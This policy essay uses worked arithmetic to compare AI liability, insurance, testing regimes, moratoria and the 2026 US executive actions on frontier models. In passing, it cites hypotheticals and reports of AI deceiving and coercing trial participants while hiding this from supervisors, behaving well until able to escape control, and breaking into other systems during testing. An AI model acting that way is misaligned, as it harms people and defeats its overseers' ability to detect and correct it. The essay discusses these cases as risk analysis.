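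Weil answers that governments can subsidise AI that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change the decision about the coding tool, and that nobody could administer a separate subsidy for each feature. He prefers negligence because under it courts can take the wider benefits into account. People who agree about the danger can disagree about strict liability because they differ on how much useful technology they expect developers to withhold.

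### The limit set by a developer's assets

A developer can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a $500 million precaution would make a $1 trillion disaster less likely, and the developer has $100 billion of assets. The precaution is worthwhile for society if it cuts the risk by more than 0.05 percentage points. The developer can lose only $100 billion, so the precaution is worthwhile for it only if the risk falls by more than 0.5 points. If the precaution cuts the risk by 0.2 points, it saves society $2 billion in expected losses, but the developer loses money on it.

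The gap grows with the size of the disaster. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of Covid-19 to the United States. The table applies the $500 million precaution to losses of these sizes.

| Loss | Cut in risk that justifies the precaution for society (points) | Cut that justifies it for the developer (points) |
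|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 5 | 5 |
| $125 billion (Katrina) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| $1 trillion | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| $16 trillion (Covid-19) | 0.003 | 0.5 |

The developer's refusal of the precaution against the $1 trillion disaster shows only that it expects the precaution to cut the risk by less than 0.5 points. An outsider might wrongly conclude that it expects a cut of less than 0.05 points. The developer also has no financial reason to reduce the damage from $1 trillion to $200 billion, because either loss would bankrupt it.

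Liability requires a surviving plaintiff, so it cannot apply after human extinction. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. On that view, ordinary liability, even perfectly applied, gives developers a reason to reduce only the smaller part of that harm.

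### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk when their systems do lesser harm. In Weil's example, an AI system running a trial of a risky drug can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that using the system created a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Divided among the participants, this gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages (a payment beyond compensation) as well as the $100,000.

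In this case, the award reveals the jury's probability exactly, since $2 billion divided by $1 trillion is 0.2%. Weil gives the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024):

punitive award = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- **N** is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate
- **CP** is the compensation due to this plaintiff
- **CT** is the total harm that the developer could be expected to cause and compensate
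- **EP** is the percentage by which the catastrophic risk falls when precautions cut this plaintiff's expected harm by 1%
- **EA** is the average of that percentage across all the compensable harm

The last two terms direct more of the money to people whose injuries are closely connected with the catastrophic risk. Suppose half of the participants were harmed by the deception and half by an ordinary dosing error. Precautions that halved the harm from deception would also halve the catastrophic risk, so EP is 1 for the first group. Halving the dosing errors would cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, so EP is 0.2 for the second. The average is 0.6, so the deceived participants get about $33 million each and the others about $7 million. The total is still $2 billion, and the developer can lower it only by reducing the catastrophic risk or by avoiding compensable harm altogether.

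The $2 billion award is correct only if the near miss was certain to happen. If the developer had expected a 10% chance of such a lawsuit, its expected payment would have been $200 million for a risk that costs other people $2 billion. An award of $20 billion would be needed to make the developer bear the whole risk. The formula gives that result if CT is the harm expected beforehand. But Weil also suggests that juries could use the harm the system actually did, which would make the award too small whenever the near miss was unlikely.

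The developer must also be able to pay the award. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times larger than the largest sum a court could collect, but only ten times larger if there are ten. For a developer that can pay $100 billion, these limits are $100 trillion and $1 trillion. Covering human extinction, valued at $80 quadrillion, would take 800,000 near misses per extinction.

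A jury might not be able to estimate a 0.2% risk of something that never happened. Weil replies that regulators face the same problem, since every programme to reduce AI risk is "premised on an estimate of the magnitude of the risks". He adds that juries will know more than regulators because they will have seen how a particular system failed. But he also wants juries to use the probability that a reasonable developer would have estimated before the failure. This removes part of the jury's advantage, because the failure can show experts which dangers to examine but can't be a reason to raise the estimate.

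American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award many times the compensation. In the drug trial, the ratio is 200 to 1. State courts or legislatures could change these rules. A supporter has to believe that they will, that near misses are common, and that precautions against near misses also reduce the catastrophic risk.

### Insurance with a fixed minimum

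In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) also proposes requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum amount of cover, and insurers would assess the risk and set the price. If the developer with $100 billion of assets bought another $100 billion of cover, the $500 million precaution would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by at least 0.25 percentage points, instead of 0.5. This assumes that the insurer notices the precaution and lowers the premium to match.

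The minimum cover that lawmakers require depends on how likely they think losses of different sizes are. Suppose they think there is a 1% chance each year of damage above $10 billion and a 0.1% chance of damage above $100 billion. They would set the minimum at $10 billion if they accept a 1% annual chance that damage exceeds the cover, and at $100 billion if they accept only a 0.1% chance. A low minimum may mean that lawmakers think large losses are unlikely, that they tolerate more risk, or that they don't expect insurers to sell more cover.

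If no insurer offers the required cover, a developer can't release its model unless it can raise enough capital of its own. Weil accepts this result. Requiring far more cover than insurers will sell would work as a ban, so supporters have to weigh the requirement as they would a ban.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would instead make developers hire independent organisations to check their safety. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own examiners, who would then have a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer, by contrast, loses its own money if it underestimates the risk. But it has no such incentive for losses beyond its own capital, and Weil concedes that very rare, extreme catastrophes will hardly affect premiums. He would make insurers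 disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the extreme risks.

### Reading a probability from a premium

Suppose an insurer charges $20 million a year for $1 billion of cover. If the policy pays out either in full or not at all, dividing the premium by the cover gives a 2% annual probability of a payout. The insurer's own estimate is probably lower, because the premium includes a loading, which pays for expenses, profit and the capital the insurer holds in reserve, and because insurers charge more for risks they don't understand well.

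| Assumption about the $20 million premium | Implied annual chance of a full payout |
|---|---|
| All of it covers expected claims | 2% |
| 40% of it is loading | 1.2% |
| 40% is loading, and uncertainty has doubled the rest | 0.6% |

The result is also too high if smaller claims are possible, because part of the premium pays for them. The price of the last slice of cover is a better guide to the chance of a large loss. If $900 million of cover costs $19.5 million and $1 billion costs $20 million, the last $100 million costs $500,000. The insurer therefore puts the annual chance of a $1 billion claim at no more than 0.5%.

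Premiums can also understate the danger. They reflect only the harm that the policy covers and that a court would make the developer pay for. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the premium would reflect about half of the harm. An insurer may also charge less than its own estimate of the losses to win customers. And if a catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer too, the insurer has no reason to charge for losses beyond its capital. A premium can therefore provide a rough upper bound on the chance of an insured loss, but not on the chance of extinction.

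Weil considers the charge for uncertainty useful because a developer can reduce it by letting the insurer examine its systems. But premiums can therefore change even if the danger does not. If an inspection halves the premium, the insurer may simply have become more certain of its original estimate.

### Nuclear, cyber and terrorism cover

Insurers have often covered risks with no history of losses. Weil's examples include the first satellite launches and nuclear reactors, which insurers covered from 1957 although none had melted down. These cases show that insurers will set prices for such risks, but not that those prices were right. Even a long record hardly helps insurers estimate the risk of rare disasters. The chance of going ten years without a catastrophe is 99% if the annual risk is 0.1%, and 90% if it is 1%.

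The nuclear insurers also took on only a small part of the risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers covered the first $60 million of damage from a reactor accident, the government promised up to $500 million more, and the operator owed nothing beyond that. The premium therefore reflected little of the risk of the worst accidents. Weil thinks this arrangement would be wrong for AI, because a cap on liability removes the developer's reason to prevent the largest disasters.

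Terrorism cover also relies on the government. Many insurers stopped offering it after the attacks of September 2001, and Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act the following year to share the cost of extreme attacks. The programme covers losses of up to $100 billion a year. Private companies were willing to insure part of the risk again mainly because taxpayers took on much of the largest losses.

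Cyber insurers receive claims every year, so they can correct their prices. When ransomware attacks surged around 2020, insurers raised premiums and began to require basic protections such as a second login step. Whether their policies have made customers much safer is disputed. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff argue from the record of cybersecurity that liability and insurance can improve AI safety only to a limited extent.

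Insurance can increase a danger, because people who have cover may take less care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. Insurers in various industries have inspected their customers, enforced safety codes and paid for research. Others have competed by charging too little, or have encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Suppose cover makes a developer careless enough to raise the risk by 10%, and the insurer's conditions remove 30% of the resulting risk. The risk falls by 23% overall. If the conditions remove only 5%, it rises by 4.5%.

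Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers, since customers already punish companies whose products hurt them. He recommends compulsory cover for catastrophic risks only, from a single specialised insurer that the developers would ideally own together. No developer could use an insurer that it alone owns. Trout argues that such a joint insurer is unlikely to appear without a legal requirement, so supporters of his plan can't point to an ordinary market as evidence that it will work. He works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the article.

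### Putting prices on written scenarios

Insurers with no past losses to study can work from hypothetical ones, as the US terrorism insurance programme already requires. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes a scenario from the programme's 2024 request for data, in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium across Atlanta. The scenario specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind speed, and insurers must estimate the property damage, lost business and workers' claims. They estimate the size of the loss (L) but not its probability (p).

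Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to estimate the probability of AI disasters. One group would write detailed accounts of possible disasters. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, would estimate the likelihood and cost of each, and officials would combine the results. The groups would repeat this regularly, gradually adding estimates for events nobody had previously imagined.

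In their basic model, the expected annual loss is the number of disasters expected each year multiplied by their average cost. Suppose underwriters assess three separate scenarios:

| Annual probability | Loss | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 billion | $100 million |
| 0.1% | $500 billion | $500 million |
| 0.01% | $10 trillion | $1 billion |

The total is $1.6 billion a year, and more than half of it comes from the least likely scenario. If the estimates are right, the true figure is higher, because the list leaves out disasters that nobody has thought of.

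Carpenter and colleagues also expect the method to reduce excessive pessimism, since writers have to explain how each disaster would unfold. But it could increase pessimism instead, because people often find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, even though each added detail makes the story less likely. A radioactive bomb at one particular corner in Atlanta is far less likely than one somewhere in the United States, so underwriters have to estimate the probability of the whole class of similar events. Weil's objection to paid auditors also applies to underwriters, who would have no money at stake unless they sold cover at the prices they suggested.

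### Sharing the loss among developers

Friedman would make the rest of the industry pay when one developer causes more damage than it can afford. He bases this on the state funds that pay the customers of bankrupt insurers. Each company's share would depend on how risky it is, judged by measures such as its training compute, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

Suppose five developers have $100 billion each, and one of them could take the $500 million precaution against a $1 trillion disaster. If the precaution cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it saves that developer $100 million in expected losses and the other four a total of $400 million, which together equal its cost. The precaution therefore pays for itself across the industry at 0.1 points, much closer to society's threshold of 0.05 than to the developer's own 0.5.

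But the developer's own incentive hasn't changed, so the result depends on what the other four do. They have to know their competitor is taking a risk and be able to pay or pressure it to stop. Friedman expects companies to agree on safety standards, share safety tools and set up joint insurance, and suggests an exemption from antitrust law to allow this. An AI catastrophe might also reduce the value of every AI company, leaving less than $500 billion to pay the damages.

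Lawmakers who adopt this plan have to judge how risky the companies are compared with one another, but they don't need to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. If they assign one company 40% of the excess and another 10%, they are treating the first as four times as risky. The shares would be the same whether the total risk was 1% or 0.001%.

Government could also provide the cover. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory programme in which developers of models above a compute threshold would pay the government to take on risks that insurers won't. The fee would depend on the risk, so the state would again have to estimate it. If the government charged the expected cost, a $100 million annual fee for $1 trillion of cover would imply a 0.01% annual probability of a full payout. Trout notes that the financial argument for government cover fails for existential risks, because governments could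 not pay for those either.

### When developers are too optimistic

Liability can fail even if developers can pay for all the harm they cause. Suppose releasing a model would bring $10 billion of benefits, all of which the developer keeps, and might cause a $1 trillion disaster. A regulator who puts the risk at 2% expects a loss of $20 billion and would forbid the release. A developer who puts it at 0.5% expects to pay $5 billion in damages, so it goes ahead. Strict liability leaves the decision to the developer, who may have the lowest estimate of the risk.

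*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models this disagreement. It finds that charging a developer for the harm it causes leads to the best decision if the developer and society agree about the risk, but not if the developer is more optimistic. The regulator could instead charge for the expected harm before release, using its own estimate. In the example, a $20 billion charge would stop the developer. But developers also decide how widely to test a model before release, and an optimistic developer will test on too many people because it overestimates the chance of a profitable release. The right charge would have to correct for this optimism, which the regulator can't observe, and developers would pretend to be more worried than they are to lower the charge.

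The model's solution is for the regulator to control the number of users in two stages. It first allows full release if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, and otherwise only a limited test. After the test, it either approves the AI system for everyone or withdraws it. Developers then all do the same thing, however optimistic they are, so the regulator doesn't need to know their beliefs.

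In the example, testing on 1% of users would have an expected harm of $200 million and a benefit of $100 million. If the test showed for certain whether the model was dangerous, the regulator would then have a 98% chance of being able to approve a harmless model worth about $10 billion. The test is clearly worth its risk. With less reliable tests, the best number of test users is

μ = κ × (α × Λ × N / κ)^(1 / (1 − α))

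up to a maximum of κ, the number that guarantees an informative result. N is the population, and α (between 0 and 1) determines how the chance of learning something rises with the size of the test, since that chance is (μ / κ)^α. Λ compares the expected future gain per person from an informative test with the expected net harm per test user now.

If N is 100 million, κ is 1 million, α is 0.5 and Λ is 0.01, the regulator should test on 250,000 people, which gives a 50% chance of an informative result. If the regulator thinks the immediate harm is twice as large, Λ halves, and the best test is on 62,500 people, with a 25% chance of an informative result. The permitted size of a test can therefore reveal something about the regulator's estimate of the risk.

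The result requires several strong assumptions. Harm has to be proportional to the number of users, so that a small test is fairly safe. This may be true of misinformation, but one test user could be enough if an AI model can help design a biological weapon, and OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during an internal test. The test also has to reveal dangers that might otherwise appear only later. The regulator must be able to withdraw the AI model, which is impossible once a developer has published its weights. If release is irreversible, the theoretical model's rule is to approve or forbid it at the start.

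The outcome is also "best" only by the regulator's estimate of the risk. If the regulator estimates 2% and the true figure is 0.5%, the rule delays or blocks a useful product. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that liability works better where developers know much more than regulators and largely agree with them, and that testing and approval work better where they disagree. Someone's choice between liability and approval may therefore be better evidence of whose risk estimate they trust than of their own estimate.

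### Smaller harms and provable causes

Weil's case for putting liability at the centre of AI policy was a reply to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, who see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate. One reason for doubt is that punitive damages depend on smaller harms happening first. Weil himself describes how a more capable system might serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape human control. Someone who expects this could put p very high and still think punitive damages useless. Weil sees no strong reason to expect so few warnings, but agrees that other policies might be necessary if they were rare. (The chance of a timely warning matters just as much to people who want to wait before regulating.)

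Victims also have to prove who caused the harm. Suppose they could do so in 30% of cases. A $5 million precaution against a $10 billion loss would then be worthwhile for the developer only if it cut the risk by at least about 0.17 percentage points, although a cut of 0.05 points would make it worthwhile for society. Courts could correct this by multiplying damages by about 3.3, if they knew the 30% figure and the developer could pay the larger award.

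A multiplier doesn't help when no one can be held liable. Weil gives the example of Meta publishing a model that helps Chinese laboratories catch up, which leads OpenAI to rush to stay ahead and release something dangerous. Meta's decision would have raised the risk, but no court would hold Meta responsible. Voters also could not sue over AI-generated disinformation that changed an election. Weil suggests that some direct regulation of open models may be necessary.

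Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability can harm the people it is meant to protect by greatly raising what they pay to insure against injury. If the rule spares someone $20 of expected harm but adds $30 to their insurance costs, they are worse off. This objection concerns C, and someone could accept it while still thinking that AI is very dangerous.

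Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages developers from investigating the risks of their own systems and disclosing what they find, because a company that studies a danger creates documents that a victim's lawyer can use later. Society would then depend for its estimate of p on developers, who have the strongest reason not to write one down. Compulsory insurance might offset this, because insurers charge more when they can't examine a system, but only if the higher premium is more than the developer fears losing in court. Ramakrishnan concludes that government agencies or neutral experts must make sure developers investigate these risks before anyone is hurt.

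## Declining to regulate, and overriding state laws

Leaving AI developers alone is also a policy, and it implies a probability in the same way as the others. Someone who rejects a rule accepts the risk that the rule would have removed, which is consistent only if

p × r × L ≤ C + S

This sets an upper limit on the product of p, r and L, but not on p alone. The four opponents in the table are voting on the $10 billion research programme from the first section. Their estimates of the chance of a $10 trillion disaster differ by up to a hundredfold, yet all four should vote no.

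| Main reason for voting no | p | r | Benefit of acting now | Cost and side harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster is very unlikely | 0.1% | 10% | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| The programme would hardly work | 10% | 0.5% | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| The programme would help a careless rival | 10% | 5% | $50 billion | $70 billion |
| A warning will probably come in time to act later | 5% | 10% | $5 billion | $10 billion |

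The second opponent should switch sides if they learn that the research would remove more than 1% of the risk. The fourth expects the programme to prevent $50 billion of harm, but thinks the government could still prevent 90% of that harm by starting after a warning.

### The moratorium and the December order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the clause in July by 99 votes to 1. The clause would also have blocked laws on deepfakes and children's safety, and some of its critics objected on principle to Congress overriding the states, so we can't infer from the vote that 99 senators feared an AI catastrophe.

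President Trump then tried to achieve much the same result without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband funding. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the department later joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. That law concerns unfair decisions about individuals, so the lawsuit is no evidence of the government's view of catastrophic risk. In June 2026 a bipartisan draft bill proposed a federal framework that would temporarily override certain state laws.

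Supporters of a federal override mostly argue about cost. In the National Artificial Intelligence Association's *Response to WH Executive Order*, its chief executive, Caleb Max, asks Congress for "one clear federal standard" to end a conflicting patchwork of state laws. Someone could want this at any level of p if the federal standard were as protective as the state laws and cheaper to follow. If it is cheaper but less protective, overriding the states is worthwhile only when p is below

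p* = (C₁ − C₂) / ((r₁ − r₂) × L)

where C₁ and r₁ are the cost and risk reduction of the state laws, and C₂ and r₂ are those of the federal standard. Suppose the state laws cost $10 billion and remove 5% of the risk of a $10 trillion disaster, while a federal standard would cost $4 billion and remove 4%. A consistent supporter of the exchange then has a p of at most 6%. If Congress overrides the states and puts nothing in their place, the limit falls to 2%. With an even chance that Congress later passes the standard, it is about 2.7%. Supporters of an override therefore need a view on whether Congress will act as well as on AI.

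### The value of waiting

Many opponents of early rules would accept them later if the danger became clear. Let w be the probability that, if a disaster is on its way, a clear warning comes early enough for the government to adopt the same policy with the same effect. Waiting then secures a benefit of w × p × r × L. Acting now adds only the remainder, so it is worthwhile if

(1 − w) × p × r × L > C

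which gives a break-even probability of

p* = C / ((1 − w) × r × L)

This leaves out side harm and the cost of acting later. For the legislators' programme, the results are:

| Chance of a timely warning (w) | Break-even probability for acting now |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 100% |

The formula also gives the minimum confidence an opponent must have in a warning. A legislator who votes to wait must put w at 80% or more if they put the risk at 5%, and at 95% or more if they put the risk at 20%.

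Including the cost of acting later changes the answer only a little. The 10% in the table falls to 9.2% if the government has to pay the $10 billion after a warning, and to 7.5% if there is also a 20% chance of a false alarm when no disaster is coming.

How well a late policy works matters much more. If a programme that starts after the warning removes only half as much risk as one that starts now, the break-even probability falls from 10% to 1.8%. But officials may also learn something while they wait that makes the later programme more effective. If w is 90% and the later programme removes a little over 11% of the risk, instead of 10%, waiting is the better choice at any p.

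A ten-year moratorium weakens this argument because it stops the states from acting on a warning. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a warning appears, and the chance that some government then responds in time is 80% if the states are free to act but 40% if only Congress can. The moratorium then cuts w from 72% to 36%, and the break-even probability for immediate federal action falls from 3.6% to 1.6%. People who oppose new rules because they expect to have time to write them later therefore have a reason to oppose the moratorium too.

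### Broughel on premature rules

*Rules for Robots*, Broughel's 2023 paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, recommends waiting for most AI risks to emerge and then dealing with each as needed. Before regulators act, Broughel wants them to show that a problem exists and is systemic, and then to compare several remedies, including doing nothing. He thinks most proposals at the time failed the first test.

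Broughel calls the likelihood of an AI takeover unclear and doesn't rely on a low p. Much of his case is about C and S. He argues that licences would protect large companies from small and open-source competitors, and that a pause might hold back well-meaning developers while hostile states and hackers carried on. He cites golden rice as an example of the harm caution can do. Scientists engineered the crop to prevent vitamin A deficiency, and by some estimates regulation delayed it by as much as ten years.

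He concedes that waiting may not work for existential risks, but adds that "presumably there will be early signs of problems before an AI apocalypse occurs". He offers no evidence for this, although the case for waiting depends on it for anyone with a p of several percent.

Broughel also compares prevention (rules that stop a danger from arising) with resilience (the wealth and flexibility to cope with it). He finds resilience better in four of eight scenarios and neither clearly better in the other four, so he concludes that resilience should be the default. But prevention could not have been better in any of the four scenarios that favor resilience, because in two of them advanced AI is impossible or harmless, so p is zero, and in the other two prevention is infeasible, so r is zero. He also weights all eight scenarios equally, although the choice between prevention and resilience depends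 on how likely each scenario is.

Broughel's demand for proof is partly a response to "Pascal's mugging", the argument that even the tiniest chance of human extinction justifies any expense. The demand is reasonable when someone multiplies an invented one-in-a-trillion risk by an enormous loss, but less so when the risk is several percent, because there can't be the kind of record he asks for if the catastrophe has never happened. He accepts strict rules when a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. His example is software that would make it easy to produce dangerous pathogens, so evidence about a model's skill in biology could change his position.

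### Normal technology and resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies and will spread gradually. They reject cost-benefit analyses that use subjective estimates of AI risk, but their policy advice still depends on judgments about r and S.

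They oppose "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open models. They think r is small because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, training keeps getting cheaper, and criminals can ignore a licensing law. They think S is large because restrictions would leave the world dependent on a few models, and a flaw in one would expose every application built on it. Computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in this way in the 2000s. Someone who accepted both claims could put p at 20% and still oppose a licence.

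Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that dangerous behaviour should show up early, while the stakes are low, because organisations try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. One objection is that a deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and say that AI can help to detect it.

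Organisations may also be less patient than this account assumes. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), finds that AI is rapidly becoming integral to American critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. If so, some of the early failures may happen where the stakes are already high.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Waiting for those measurements did little harm because the possible impact was seven years away. People who expect dangerous AI within two years can agree that the risk is speculative and still think there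 is no time to wait for the research.

Instead of nonproliferation, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience. Their proposals include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and help for defenders who want to use AI. They describe three of their four groups of measures as "no regret" policies that will help whatever AI turns out to be like. In the formula, if N is the benefit a measure brings even without any danger from AI, then

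p* = (C − N) / (r × L)

Suppose screening orders for synthetic DNA costs $1 billion. If it prevents $1.2 billion of harm unrelated to AI, supporting it requires no belief about AI. If it prevents only $400 million, the expected reduction in harm from AI has to be worth at least the other $600 million. With an r of 10% and a loss of $1 trillion, p must be at least 0.6%. A measure can help in every possible future and still cost more than it is worth, so calling it "no regret" requires an estimate of N.

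Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their fourth group, which includes releasing open models, might make a superintelligence harder to control, but they recommend pursuing it cautiously for now. Suppose open releases bring $100 billion of benefits but, if an uncontrollable superintelligence is possible, raise the chance of every American dying by one percentage point. At $10 million a life, that increase is an expected loss of $34 trillion, so the releases are worthwhile only if the chance that such a superintelligence is possible is below about 0.3%. A person who puts that chance at 10% could accept the first three groups and reject the fourth.

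One can also reject their view of AI and keep much of their advice. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes the comparison with past technologies but allows that their policy conclusions may be correct, because slowing down defenders is especially dangerous when attackers are gaining strength quickly. This argument assumes that S is large, and it becomes more persuasive as p rises.

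In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan described their position in terms that concede more to the other side. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. They criticise both people who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. For example, they agree that clinical trials will delay AI-designed drugs, and want researchers to ask how to make trials faster. They call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central. Their new research organisation, STABL, will also look for early signs that AI can automate AI research, which would be a direct investment in w.

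Slow adoption is a good reason to expect warnings about harms that arise as organisations adopt AI, but a weaker reason to expect them about deliberate attacks. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers don't have to go through slow organisational change. Against such attacks they rely on resilience, citing the software industry's survival of earlier tools that found flaws far faster than people could. They also admit that the US government has invested little in resilience, because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation among agencies, all of which Washington does badly. That failing would lower r for their own proposals, and w for anyone who expects the same government to respond quickly to a warning.

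### The voluntary framework of June 2026

The Trump administration changed course after a warning of this kind. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could help attackers exploit the software flaws it found. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site, new capabilities in frontier models prompted an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June.

In his executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump still credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to adopt "overly burdensome regulation". The order directs two security agencies to develop classified tests to identify "covered frontier models", within 60 days according to SiliconANGLE. Developers of these models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to A&O Shearman's *White House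 issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. The order rules out compulsory licensing. Trump had withdrawn an earlier version amid concerns that it could make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Those concerns are about C and S, so officials could have held them even if they thought the models were very dangerous.

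A voluntary scheme costs little, but its r depends on who takes part. If the review removes 20% of the risk from each model it covers, and the participating developers account for a quarter of the total risk, r is 5%. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead*, argues for binding rules on similar grounds. She thinks the order contains the framework for a workable system, but that making it optional was a mistake.

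Within two weeks, on 12 June, the Commerce Department took the much more forceful step of using export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. It did not let them return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI …*, regards the result as licensing in practice, although in October the government had still not published its framework.

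On one set of assumptions, these actions contradict the order. If the withdrawal cost Anthropic and its customers $2 billion and removed half the risk of a $100 billion cyberattack, it would break even at a 4% chance of the attack. A compulsory review that cost $100 million and removed a tenth of the same risk would break even at 1%. On these figures, an official who supported the withdrawal should have supported the review too.

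The two decisions are consistent if officials thought the average new model was fairly safe, kept the rules light, and waited to intervene until they learned something alarming about particular models. But their motives may have had little to do with p. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the directive as a halt to foreign use, which suggests a concern about who had the models as well as what the models could do. The government had also clashed with Anthropic before and had designated it a supply chain risk.

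In a reply to Thompson published before the order, Kapoor and Narayanan called an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies for what others might do with their products, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They placed voluntary testing low on this scale. The June withdrawal would rank much higher, and it happened under an administration that had ruled out compulsory licensing.

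Opponents of legislation have to compare its cost with the cost of what officials will do without it, and officials may still intervene. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, criticises the order for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding ordinary rulemaking. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some people in an industry that had bet on Trump's hands-off approach wanted a return to Biden-style regulation. If unpredictable interventions without a statute cost $2 billion a year, a law that cost $500 million a year and made them unnecessary would save money even if p were zero.

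### Whether a warning would come in time

Waiting works only if a sign of the danger appears, people recognise it, a government responds, and the response takes effect before the disaster. If each step has an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, w is about 41%, and the legislators' programme breaks even at a risk of 1.7%. For w to reach 90%, each step needs about a 97% chance of success.

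Events in 2026 are encouraging about the first step. Anthropic discovered Mythos Preview's capabilities before releasing it to the public. The Hugging Face break-in and the OpenAI agents' conduct on government websites also became public, and neither was a catastrophe.

It is less certain that officials would recognise a warning sign. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer 2026) rejects a common description of AI misbehaviour in its title, though the essay accepts that the systems pose risks. One official may see an incident as the beginning of a loss of control, while another sees an ordinary software fault. People who intend to wait before regulating could reduce this problem by saying in advance which events would change their minds.

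OpenAI needed a second pause in September, so its first had not prevented further trouble. The government took longer to act. Huang was already discussing Mythos Preview in April, Trump signed the order in June, and the deadline for the classified tests fell in August. Kapoor and Narayanan think rival states can match frontier capabilities within months, which is about how long these steps took. Export controls were much faster, but they depended on one administration's discretion.

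Legislation takes even longer. The EU's compute threshold took about three years to become enforceable, and California's weaker replacement for SB 1047 took effect more than a year after the original bill passed. If a disaster comes six months after the first clear warning, a legislature that starts work after the warning will probably be too late.

How much we can learn about w from these events also depends on the kind of danger. Cyberattacks tend to come in many sizes, so small ones can provide warning of large ones, but a deceptive system might provide no such warning. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, worries about capabilities that emerge without even the developers expecting them. In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan report that he thinks such risks justify extraordinary rules, including limits on what companies can release. If he is right about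 how capabilities emerge, the warning could come at the same time as the danger.

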